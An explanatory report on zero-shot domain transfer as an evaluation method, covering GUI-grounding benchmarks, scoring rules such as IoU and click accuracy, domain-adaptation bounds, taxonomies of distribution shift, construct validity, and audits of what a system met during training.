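# Zero-Shot Domain Transfer as an Evaluation Method: What Benchmarks Without Training Splits Show About Generalisation

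## What a zero-shot transfer test is and why people trust it

A zero-shot transfer test scores a machine-learning system on a dataset from which it received no training examples. The system has trained on the same kind of task, but with items from other sources. For instance, a team might train a system to find objects in photographs, then test it, without further training, on photographs that another group collected and labelled for another purpose. If the system still scores well, people take this as evidence that it generalises, meaning that it learned to find objects beyond the pictures it trained on.

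Researchers run such tests on many tasks, including image classification, object detection and text retrieval. The running example here is finding the thing that a phrase describes. In a photograph, the phrase might be "the cup on the left", and the answer is a box around the cup. Researchers call the phrase a referring expression and the task referring-expression comprehension. On a screenshot, the phrase is an instruction such as "open the settings menu", and the answer is the place to click. This version is called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. Software agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen depend on it, because an agent that chooses the right button still fails if it clicks in the wrong place.

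The source data are everything the system trained on before the test, and the target benchmark is the dataset it is then scored on. Any difference between the two, whether in images, wording, labels or task, is a distribution shift.

### What an ordinary test score leaves open

The usual procedure divides one dataset into three splits. Developers fit the system on the training split and use the validation split to choose settings, such as how long to train or which version to keep. They hold back the test split until the end, then publish the system's score on it. Holding it back exposes memorisation, because a system that has only stored its training examples will fail on new ones.

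Developers normally split a dataset at random, so the training, validation and test portions share the regularities that come from how the dataset was made: where the images came from, how large they are, how the annotators phrased their descriptions and how tightly they drew their boxes. These regularities are the dataset's style. If the described object in a collection of photographs is nearly always the largest of its kind in the frame, a system can read only the word "cup" in a description, pick the largest cup, and do well on all three portions. Comparing the three scores won't reveal the problem, but the system will fail on a collection whose annotators often described small objects in the background.

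In a 2020 position paper, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Tal Linzen, a linguist who studies neural networks, criticised the standard way of evaluating language models. Developers pre-train a model to predict words on a corpus of any size, fine-tune it (train it further) on the training set of one task, and test it on items from the same distribution as that training set. Linzen objected that this procedure favours whatever architecture can absorb the most text, since nobody limits the pre-training corpus. He also objected that it rewards a model for capturing detailed statistical patterns in one dataset, whether or not those patterns hold for the same task elsewhere, since the test items match the fine-tuning items. He pointed out that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less text and apply it to new tasks consistently, and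 he wanted evaluations that reward machines for doing the same.

A zero-shot transfer test addresses only the objection that the training and test data are matched. It doesn't account for the size of the source data. A system trained on most of the web may do well on a dataset from another source because the web contained many similar examples.

A test that resembles the training data can hide large differences between models. *GUI-Actor* (2025) compares a model that selects regions of a screenshot directly with a baseline that writes coordinates as text, both trained on the same collection of about a million screenshots. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark of everyday phone, desktop and web screens, the region-selecting model scored 88.3% and the baseline 85.1%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses full screens of professional software, they scored 40.7% and 15.6%. Coordinate-writing baselines also kept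 improving on ScreenSpot until they had seen 80 to 90% of the data, while their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro peaked early and then declined. Anyone tracking only ScreenSpot would have kept training and made the model worse on ScreenSpot-Pro. However, ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are far smaller as well as less familiar, so the gap reflects both distribution shift and greater difficulty.

### Unseen classes, unseen datasets, unseen tasks

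"Zero-shot" means "with no examples", and writers differ on what there were no examples of.

In computer vision, "zero-shot" has an older meaning, which is recognising object categories absent from training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe this as the usual meaning in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. For example, an experimenter leaves every zebra out of the training set, gives the system the word or a description, and tests it on zebras. Success supports the claim that the system can recognise a category it knows only through language. It is weak evidence that the system can handle new cameras or new annotators, because the zebra pictures may come from the same collection as the horse pictures used in training.

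Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" in a broader sense, to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, even if every class is familiar. The phrase "zero-shot domain transfer" was in use for this by 2021, when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to their object detector GLIP in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*. GLIP treats detection as a matching problem. The user lists the categories in a text prompt, and the model aligns regions of the image with phrases in the list. To test GLIP on COCO, a standard detection dataset, they kept COCO's images out of the training data. They did not deliberately exclude any categories, and they expected their text-rich training data to cover many rare ones, so they distinguish their setting from zero-shot detection. A good score in this setting supports the claim that a skill survives a change of data source, but not that the system can find kinds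 of object it was never shown. This report uses "zero-shot domain transfer" in this sense.

In its most ambitious sense, "zero-shot" means testing a model on a task it was not explicitly trained to do. Radford and colleagues trace their interest in zero-shot tests to language models that learned such tasks. One model, trained only to generate Wikipedia articles, could reliably transliterate names between languages. A high score on this kind of test supports the claim that a model can learn what to do from a description or from incidental exposure.

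Papers use the term "zero-shot" differently, so a reader has to check what each one withheld from the model. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) uses "zero-shot generalization" for tasks or domains that are entirely new to a model, and "zero-shot transfer" for training on one dataset and then working on a related one. The task was to check claims by building proofs in natural logic, a formal system that operates directly on phrases. Using a general language model that had never seen such a proof counted as zero-shot generalization. Fine-tuning the same model on one set of annotated proofs and running it on another dataset would count as zero-shot transfer. In the experiments, systems trained on annotated data did poorly on new domains, and a prompted model without such training beat them on every dataset of real-world claims.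 This is evidence against assuming that training on a related dataset must help, but the prompted model was also newer (Llama 3, against BART and Flan-T5), which may explain part of its advantage.

What a zero-shot transfer test measures also depends on the dataset. Radford and colleagues wanted it to measure how well a system learns tasks, and their best-known result fits that aim. CLIP reached 76.2% on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet, matching an established network called ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. But they point out that researchers built many popular image datasets to compare generic methods, with no particular task in mind. SVHN plausibly measures the reading of street numbers in Google Street View photographs. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, doesn't correspond to a clear task, though its distribution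 is clear because the pictures came from an earlier collection called TinyImages. On datasets like CIFAR-10, they write, zero-shot transfer measures robustness to distribution shift more than task generalisation.

The same holds for GUI grounding. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, trained a model on more than 13 million labelled screen elements. A model trained this way has already learned to click, so testing it on a new set of screenshots can show whether that skill carries over to other screens and other people's instructions. This finding is narrower but, for most buyers, more useful.

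### The case for publishing no training split

Some benchmark designers release only test items. The main attraction is that nobody can fit the benchmark's quirks directly. If its annotators always called the sidebar a "panel", or drew their boxes a little too wide, competing models would all learn those habits from a training split, and part of each later gain in score would come from that.

The protection is partial, because the test inputs are public even when no training labels exist. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, trained on the images and instructions of ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected edition of ScreenSpot, without using the answers. The model made 16 attempts at each item, and the training procedure rewarded those that overlapped with the region where most of them agreed. A small open model's score on that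 benchmark rose from 80.11% to 85.14%. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) uses the same general method, adapting separately to each benchmark on all of its available inputs. Both papers disclose this, and adapting to unlabelled screens may be a good way to run a product, but the resulting scores no longer show how a system performs on inputs it has not seen before.

Test data can also influence results less visibly, through the choice of settings. Without a validation split, developers must either fix their settings beforehand or choose them some other way, and it is tempting to look at test scores. Strong and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.5 because they had only two possible answers and no validation data to tune on. *GUI-Actor* used a threshold of 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on the two easier ScreenSpot sets. There may be a sound reason for using different values,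 but readers should ask how they were chosen.

Another argument for trusting zero-shot tests is that they can cover many datasets. Because the test involves no fitting, adding a dataset takes only the time to run it, so researchers can test the same unchanged model on a long and varied list. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, from satellite images to actions in video. If they had fine-tuned it for each one, their results would have described more than 30 different models.

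People also trust the test because it resembles real use. Someone who installs a screen agent does not first label a few thousand screenshots of their accounting software. Li, Zhang and colleagues had this in mind when they assembled 13 public detection datasets, many of them built for a specific application, such as detecting potholes, hands seen from a first-person view, or dogs and people in infrared images. If a system works on these datasets from a text prompt alone, its users don't have to label images themselves.

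The resemblance is weaker for specialised work. An organisation with one fixed and valuable task will often pay for some labels, and then performance after a little training matters more than performance with none. Radford and colleagues were also unsure whether a zero-shot score, as opposed to a score from a test that allows a few examples, is meaningful for hard tasks of which the learner has no experience. For example, CLIP did badly at detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes, but so would almost anyone without instruction.

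### Two items scored by hand

An invented photograph shows two cups on a table and is paired with the phrase "the cup on the left". Positions are measured in pixels from the top left corner. The annotator's box around the left cup runs from 100 to 180 across and from 200 to 300 down, so it is 80 wide and 100 high, with an area of 8,000.

The system predicts a box from 110 to 200 across and from 190 to 290 down, with an area of 9,000. The two boxes overlap from 110 to 180 across and from 200 to 290 down, which is 70 by 90, or 6,300. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the overlap by the total area that the boxes cover together:

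IoU = 6,300 ÷ (8,000 + 9,000 − 6,300) = 6,300 ÷ 10,700 ≈ 0.59

In referring-expression comprehension, a prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one passes. Another system might include the saucer, with a box from 80 to 210 across and from 190 to 330 down. This box contains the whole of the annotator's box, but its area is 18,200, so the IoU is 8,000 ÷ 18,200, or about 0.44. The prediction counts as a miss even though the system plainly found the right cup.

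Predictions on screens are scored differently, because an agent needs a place to click rather than a neat outline. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses click accuracy, the share of test items on which the predicted location falls inside the correct element's box. If a system produces a box, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) takes its centre as the click. The saucer box would have passed under that rule, since its centre, at 145 across and 260 down, lies well inside the annotator's box.

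*GUI-Actor* supplies a real instruction for the screenshot, "check shopping cart", and the annotator marked the cart icon at the top right of the page. If the screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels and the icon's box runs from 1780 to 1820 across and from 24 to 64 down, a click at (1801, 47) scores 1. A click at (1822, 47), two pixels too far right, scores 0, the same as a click in the opposite corner. A click on the words "shopping cart" in the middle of the page also scores 0, although those words are clickable too in the original example. The rule measures agreement with the annotator, which is nearly always, but not in this case, the same as being right.

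Click accuracy is simple, but it records only a hit or a miss, which hides finer errors of position. Wu, Wu and colleagues therefore report IoU as well. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* adds two conventions that make entries easier to compare. Systems use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely output at each step instead of sampling, and the overall score is a micro-average, which counts every item equally regardless of which program it came from.

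### Five screen benchmarks and where they stand

Cheng and colleagues published ScreenSpot in 2024, with over 600 screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Its 1,272 instructions point either to text or to icons and other small controls. They selected items that were absent from the training resources of the time, but systems built since may have trained on them. Later the same year, Wu, Wu and colleagues had to remove ScreenSpot entries from a public training collection before using it. They also found annotation errors in about 11.32% of the items, corrected them and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2, which has the same number of items.

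Li, Meng and colleagues thought ScreenSpot was too easy and its screenshots, often cropped from a larger screen, were unrealistic. To build ScreenSpot-Pro, they asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to capture tasks during their normal work. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, square targets of those sizes would be about 38 and 204 pixels wide.

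Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) dispute this realism in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*. They object that ScreenSpot-Pro inflates difficulty by using extreme resolutions that rarely occur in ordinary computing. They have a point, because the data collectors switched off monitor scaling, which many people with sharp screens rely on to keep buttons legible. Their own benchmark, OSWorld-G, takes screenshots of ordinary size from recorded runs of agents in OSWorld, a test environment for computer use. Its 564 items include precise tasks such as placing the cursor between two characters. Another 54 are deliberately impossible, such as an instruction to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible, and the correct response is to refuse. In 2025 almost no model refused. If the impossible items count, a system that always clicks can score at most 510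 out of 564, or 90.4%. Each item also has a second wording that requires no knowledge of the software.

*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the group. It collects screens from 83 open-source desktop programs, with an average of 71 labelled elements per screen. Its GUI grounding part has 5,479 items in three styles of wording: 1,772 basic items name the element, 1,772 functional items describe what it does, and 1,935 spatial items place it relative to a neighbour, as in "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"

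| Benchmark | Grounding items | Contents | High score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | Phone, desktop and web screens | 91.1% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | The same, with errors corrected | 95.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | Full screens of professional software | 93.2% |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | Desktop screens, some with impossible instructions | 81.2% |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | Open-source desktop programs, three styles of wording | 62.0% |

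Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen very quickly. The best model scored 18.9% when the benchmark launched in early 2025. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 93.17%, and *MHVF* (2026) lists the older GPT-5.5 at 87.9% when a procedure crops the screen in stages around the likely target. Models built specially for screens score lower, with the two best in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) comparison at 76.6% and 74.1%. Some of these tests give the model one look at the screen and others give it several, so small differences between the scores mean little.

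Scores on ScreenSpot-v2 have hardly any room to improve. Xie and colleagues called the benchmark saturated in 2025, at about 90%. The *GroundAnything* model gained only 0.71 points over its baseline there, roughly nine items, but 6.56 points on OSWorld-G. On the original ScreenSpot, *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 91.1% for an open model that takes a second, closer look at promising regions.

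UI-Vision remains difficult. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* gives scores of 62.0% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 53.2% for its own 9-billion-parameter model. When the benchmark appeared, the best system, UI-TARS-72B, scored 25.5%. *GroundGUI* (2026) reports that UI-TARS-72B scored 31.4% on the basic wording and 30.5% on the functional wording, but only 14.7% on the spatial wording.

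## Stating the claim the score is meant to support

Someone who quotes a score like Seed 2.1 Pro's 62.0% on UI-Vision may be making any of four claims, and stronger claims need more evidence besides the score.

The weakest claim is that the system performs this well on UI-Vision without having trained on it. The score directly supports this claim if the developers kept UI-Vision out of the source data and the benchmark has enough items to keep sampling error small.

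A buyer usually also wants the score to show that the system will do about as well on datasets made in a similar way, such as screens from other open-source desktop programs, captured and labelled by the same procedure. All of UI-Vision's items come from 83 programs, so its score is much better evidence about those programs than about others. A tester can check how much this matters by computing accuracy for each program separately. If it ranges from 30% to 90%, the average is a poor guide to any one new program. The best evidence would be a new set of items, built by the same procedure from programs not in the benchmark.

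A stronger claim is that the system is robust to a named kind of variation, such as a change in how the instruction identifies its target. An average can't support this claim. If every item counts equally, a system could reach 62% on UI-Vision by getting 80% on the basic and functional wordings and 29% on the spatial wording. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes three designs that give better evidence. A stratified evaluation splits one test set by a feature and compares the parts, as UI-Vision does with its three wordings. A shifted evaluation compares average scores on two datasets that differ in a specific way. A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about each item and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Contrastive evaluations are the easiest to interpret, because in the other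 two designs the items may also differ in difficulty.

The strongest claim is that the system has a general capability, such as understanding graphical interfaces. Supporting this claim requires results from datasets that differ in many ways and an argument that those datasets measure understanding.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statisticians treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a target distribution, meaning all the inputs and correct answers that the same collection process would produce if it ran forever. A system's score on the sample estimates its expected accuracy, which is the probability that it gets the next item from that process right. This calculation does not involve any other distribution.

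Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still guarantee when a classifier trains on one distribution and faces another. Their result covers classifiers that choose between two answers, so it doesn't apply directly to clicking on a screenshot, but it shows what transfer depends on. Without the term that allows for estimating from limited samples, it reads:

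target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on new items from the source distribution, and the target error is the same quantity for the target distribution.

The divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are, relative to this type of classifier. Any two classifiers of this type disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all such pairs, so its definition doesn't involve labels.

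The last term, λ (lambda), is the sum of the best joint predictor's error rates on the two distributions. The best joint predictor is the single classifier for which this sum is lowest.

Suppose a classifier decides whether an element on a screen is clickable. It was trained on phone screens, where it is wrong 5% of the time, and will be applied to desktop screens, the target domain. The two classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains disagree on 4% of phone elements and 16% of desktop elements, so half the divergence is 12 percentage points. The best joint predictor is wrong on 2% of phone elements and 4% of desktop elements, so λ, the sum of these error rates, is 6%.

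target error ≤ 5% + 12% + 6% = 23%

The proof uses the same numbers. On phones, the classifier and the joint predictor can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 2% = 7% of elements. Their disagreement rate can be at most 12 points higher on desktops, or 19%. The classifier can be wrong about a desktop element only if it disagrees with the joint predictor or the joint predictor is wrong too, so its error rate on desktops is at most 19% + 4% = 23%.

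Suppose a transfer test finds that the classifier's error on desktop screens is only 8%. The bound doesn't let the tester conclude that the classifier will also cope with factory control panels, because the 8% isn't one of its terms. Control panels have their own divergence from phone screens and their own λ. If half the divergence is 30 points and λ is 25%, the bound is 60%, which is uninformative because tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. The tester could use the 8% by treating desktops as the source, but would then need the divergence between desktops and control panels, and a λ for that pair.

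λ is the harder of the two to find, because estimating it takes labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. Nor can a tester safely ignore it. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, reducing the divergence may not be enough if no predictor does well on both domains.

Even where λ is small, the bound can be too loose to use. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. They approximated the divergence by training another classifier to tell the two products' reviews apart. The more easily it can do this, the larger the divergence. As the theory suggests, more distant products gave higher errors on clothing. But for books and DVDs the distance alone came to well over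 one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The problem is worse with large neural networks. If two networks of the same type can agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, half the divergence is 100%. For current systems, the bound is more useful as a list of things to check than as a calculation.

### Naming what shifted

The first thing to check is whether the inputs changed, the correct answers changed, or both. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, build this distinction into a classification of generalisation tests known as the GenBench taxonomy. They drew it up from a review of 449 papers on natural language processing (NLP), but it also suits images and screens. It starts from the probability of meeting an input x with the correct answer y:

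p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how common the input x is, and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the correct answer to x. Either factor can change.

| Type of shift | What changes | Example on screens |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, p(x) | New programs or phrasings, same rules for what counts as correct |
| Label | The correct answers, p(y \| x) | Same kinds of screen and instruction, but annotators box the whole menu row instead of its icon |
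| Full | Both | New programs and new labelling rules |
| Assumed | Unknown, because nobody has compared the datasets | A commercial model with undisclosed training data |

A drop in score under covariate shift is a failure of the system, because the task stayed the same. Under label shift, the score may drop only because the system follows another group's convention. In the shopping-cart example, one set of annotators might accept only the icon and another only the words. No predictor can satisfy both on the same page, so λ is high however similar the screenshots are.

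Many zero-shot tests of commercial models fall into the category that Hupkes and colleagues call "assumed", which covers studies that claim to test generalisation without establishing how the training and test data differ, sometimes because the training data are not public. Such a test can support the claim that the system works on this dataset, but not that it is robust to new programs, since the programs tested may have been in its training data.

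The taxonomy has four other axes. The first two are the motivation for the test and the type of generalisation it addresses, such as across domains, languages or tasks. The third is the source of the shift. Two groups who collect screenshots independently produce a natural shift, which is realistic but changes many things at once. An experimenter who generates the test items can change one thing and so identify what caused a drop in the score. The last axis is the stage of training whose data the test differs from. The developers of OS-ATLAS, for instance, can compare a benchmark with the labelled elements they trained on. For a general model prompted to click, the comparison is with all of its pre-training data, which few outsiders can inspect.

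Hupkes and colleagues suggest that authors record all five choices on a one-page evaluation card. Filling in the card before running a test quickly shows which claim the test could support.

### Why equal scores can hide different systems

D'Amour and colleagues provide the best argument for running transfer tests. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, then determine which model the developers get.

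D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Growth is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 5 days, but also if β is 0.4 per day and D is 10 days. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well but predict different epidemics later. In one pair that they plot, the predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

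The same thing happens with neural networks. In one experiment, 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation grew much less on some other tests, to 0.3 points for brightened images and 0.2 for ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

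D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model meant for clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They repeated the last stage of its training ten times with different seeds. The ten versions performed similarly on ordinary test images, but on photographs from a type of camera absent from training, their performance varied more than the smaller number of images could explain. A hospital with that camera would need test results from it to know whether it was buying one of the better versions.

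However, one transfer test is not enough to choose a model for every use. Among the 50 ResNets, accuracy on one kind of corrupted image had little relation to accuracy on another, so the copy that was most accurate on pixelated images was not a safe choice for blurred ones. Scores usually go together mainly because stronger systems tend to do better on everything, but these copies had almost the same overall ability.

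Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed that effect. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training they repeatedly tested each model on seven datasets from other sources, then subtracted the part of each score that ordinary test accuracy predicted. (Measures of effective robustness rest on a similar idea.) The remainders did not consistently rise and fall together, as would be expected if generalisation were a single quality. The same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another.

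Their raw scores also illustrate the difference between doing well on similar datasets and being robust. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, scored 96.1% on SNLI's own test items and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. SNLI and MNLI were both crowdsourced, and Hupkes and colleagues describe both as prone to giveaways in the wording, such as negation signalling a contradiction. PAWS is a challenge set designed so that such shortcuts fail. The model may therefore have reached 86.0% on MNLI partly through a shortcut that works on both crowdsourced datasets. The models are old and were trained here on only 128 examples, so the scores themselves are of historical interest only.

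Newer evidence is more encouraging about moderate shifts, but not about large ones. In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, each with seven styles of prompt, on picking out the words in news text that refer to times and events. Combinations of model and prompt that did better on the original sentences usually also did better on altered vocabulary, deliberate misspellings and full-length documents, but that advantage was much less reliable on clinical notes. For events, the ranking on clinical notes correlated negatively with the rankings on the other tests, and the models missed between 66.7% and 79.5% of the events that annotators had marked. Iqbal and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar vocabulary is the cause. Clinical annotators could also have a different idea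 of what counts as an event, which would make this partly a label shift.

### From datasets to a capability

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding first whether a claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something we can measure directly, such as the share of correct clicks on a given set of screens. A construct is an abstract quality we can only infer, such as understanding interfaces. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of unobservable qualities such as personality.

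Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For a benchmark built on screenshots, the background concept might be "understanding interfaces". The systematized concept makes that precise, for example "given a screenshot and an instruction that refers to one visible element, indicates a point inside that element". The measurement instrument is the benchmark with its scoring rule, and the measurements are the individual hits and misses. They say that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Writing out the systematized concept shows how much of the background concept it omits, such as noticing that the requested element isn't there.

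*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Content validity requires the test to cover all the important parts of the ability. A grounding benchmark without impossible instructions lacks content validity if its score is meant to support a claim about understanding interfaces. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them not to follow scores on tests of something else. For example, if enlarging the screenshots removes most of a model's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark was largely measuring whether the model can see small details. Predictive validity requires scores to predict later performance, such as how many tasks an agent completes.

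Few benchmarks come with all of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when two reviewers coded the same paper. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) still described the validity of most benchmarks as underdeveloped.

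Averaging more benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed many results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Standard factor analysis, which explains many scores in terms of a few hidden abilities, produced one dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that treats size as an influence on ability and allows for measurement error in the scores. Its ability estimates predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method based on size and performance trends.

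Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rated 16,108 test items from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge an item demands. Many benchmarks demanded abilities their designers hadn't meant to test, or lacked items at some levels of the abilities they had meant to test. Zhou and colleagues recorded which demands a model could meet and used this to predict its success on individual items from new benchmarks. These predictions were better than those from the alternative methods they tried. To make a similar case for a model's general ability to use interfaces, evaluators would need to predict, from its results on some screen benchmarks, which items it will get right on another.

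## Checking what the system has already met

Without a training split, developers can't fit a benchmark's labels directly, but the source data may still contain related material. The benchmark's photographs may come from a collection that most developers train on, or its annotators may have labelled a training set under the same instructions. Exposure means that a system has already met some of a benchmark's content, classes, wording or inputs, or its task. Every capable system has some exposure, if only to the task, so no system would pass an audit that required none. A useful audit establishes what was new to the system, because the score is evidence of transfer only to what was new.

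The table lists the checks in order, from exposure that nearly every system has to exposure that can invalidate the test.

| Exposure | How to check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Compare the benchmark's label list with the labels and captions in the source data, and count examples | Synonyms, and objects that no caption mentions |
| Images | Search for exact and near duplicates | Other pictures of the same scene or in the same style |
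| Applications or websites | Compare lists of programs, sites or institutions | Close relatives, such as two shops built on one template |
| Annotation procedure | Compare authors, contractors, guidelines and instruction templates | Habits that nobody wrote down |
| Test inputs | Find out whether any stage of training or adaptation used the benchmark's images or instructions | Use that the developers did not disclose |
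| Test answers | Search the source data for test items, then score the system on new or altered ones | Reworded copies, and anything in data that outsiders can't inspect |

### Classes: GLIP on COCO

GLIP, the detector that takes its categories from a text prompt, is a good case for the first check because its developers published the comparisons an auditor needs. Their scores are in average precision (AP), the usual measure for object detection.

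A detector returns many boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To compute AP for the class "cup", the scorer sorts the predicted cup boxes from highest to lowest confidence and works down the list. A box is a hit if its IoU with an annotated cup reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has matched that cup. At each point on the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that were hits, and recall is the share of annotated cups found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

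Suppose the test images contain four cups and the detector returns five boxes, which turn out to be hit, hit, miss, hit, miss. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4. The detector never finds the fourth cup, which therefore contributes zero:

AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69

COCO computes average precision (AP) at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, averages the results over the thresholds and its 80 classes, and multiplies by 100. A detector that finds every object but draws loose boxes will score much lower at the strict thresholds, so an AP of 43.6 doesn't mean that the detector found 43.6% of the objects.

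Li and colleagues also tested how well an ordinary detector would do on COCO without training on its images. They used DyHead-T, which has a fixed list of classes and can't read a prompt. They trained it on Objects365, a detection dataset of 660,000 images and 365 classes, including all 80 of COCO's. At test time they restricted its predictions to those 80.

| System | Training data | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|
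| DyHead-T | Objects365 | 43.6 |
| GLIP-T (A), the same detector matching regions to words | Objects365 | 42.9 |
| GLIP-T (B), which also mixes image and text features earlier | Objects365 | 44.9 |
| GLIP-T (C) | Objects365 and 0.8 million images with human-labelled phrases | 46.7 |
| GLIP-T | The same and 4 million captioned web images | 46.3 |

DyHead-T has no language ability, yet it reaches 93% of GLIP-T (C)'s score. GLIP's differences from DyHead-T add only about 3 points here. Class overlap alone does not explain the other 43.6 points, because a model also learns to find the edges of objects from any detection dataset.

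Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows more clearly how much the choice of detection data matters. They trained GLIP on different detection datasets and tested each version on COCO. It scored 26.9 with Visual Genome (minus its COCO images), 29.9 with OpenImages and 44.9 with Objects365. Adding the human-labelled phrases raised these scores by only 2.3, 3.7 and 1.8 points. The 15-point advantage of Objects365 over OpenImages probably isn't all due to class names, since OpenImages also has people, cars and dogs. Objects365's annotators tried to box every instance of every class, as COCO's did, and that may have helped too. Li and colleagues list "close domain overlap" between Objects365 and COCO among the reasons for GLIP's score.

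GLIP's COCO result is therefore good evidence that a detector can find familiar classes in another group's photographs. LVIS, which relabels COCO's photographs with over 1,000 classes, many of them rare, is more useful for showing that training on text helps a detector find unfamiliar things. Adding human-labelled phrases to the training data raised AP on LVIS's rare classes from 13.5 to 17.7, and adding web captions raised it to 20.8, although the captions made no useful difference on COCO. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on small application datasets. The versions without phrase data did very badly on potholes and on hands seen from a first-person view, which Objects365's class list doesn't cover.

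### How often the system met each class

Comparing two lists of classes doesn't distinguish a class with ten examples from one with a million. In a 2024 paper, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues counted examples instead. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and searched for them in five collections of images and captions used to train models like CLIP. An image counted towards a concept if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger recognised it in the picture.

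Across the models they tested, performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 10 points, each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 points, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for close resemblance between training and test images, so duplicates don't explain it.

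The link between a class's frequency in the source data and the system's accuracy on it is still a correlation, and common things may also be easier to recognise. But frequency is more useful to an auditor than a yes-or-no answer about whether the system has met the class. If the source data are searchable, the auditor can group the benchmark's classes by frequency and report accuracy for each group. A system that scores 90% on common classes and 30% on rare ones may average 80% on a benchmark of household objects, which would mislead a buyer who wants to detect laboratory equipment.

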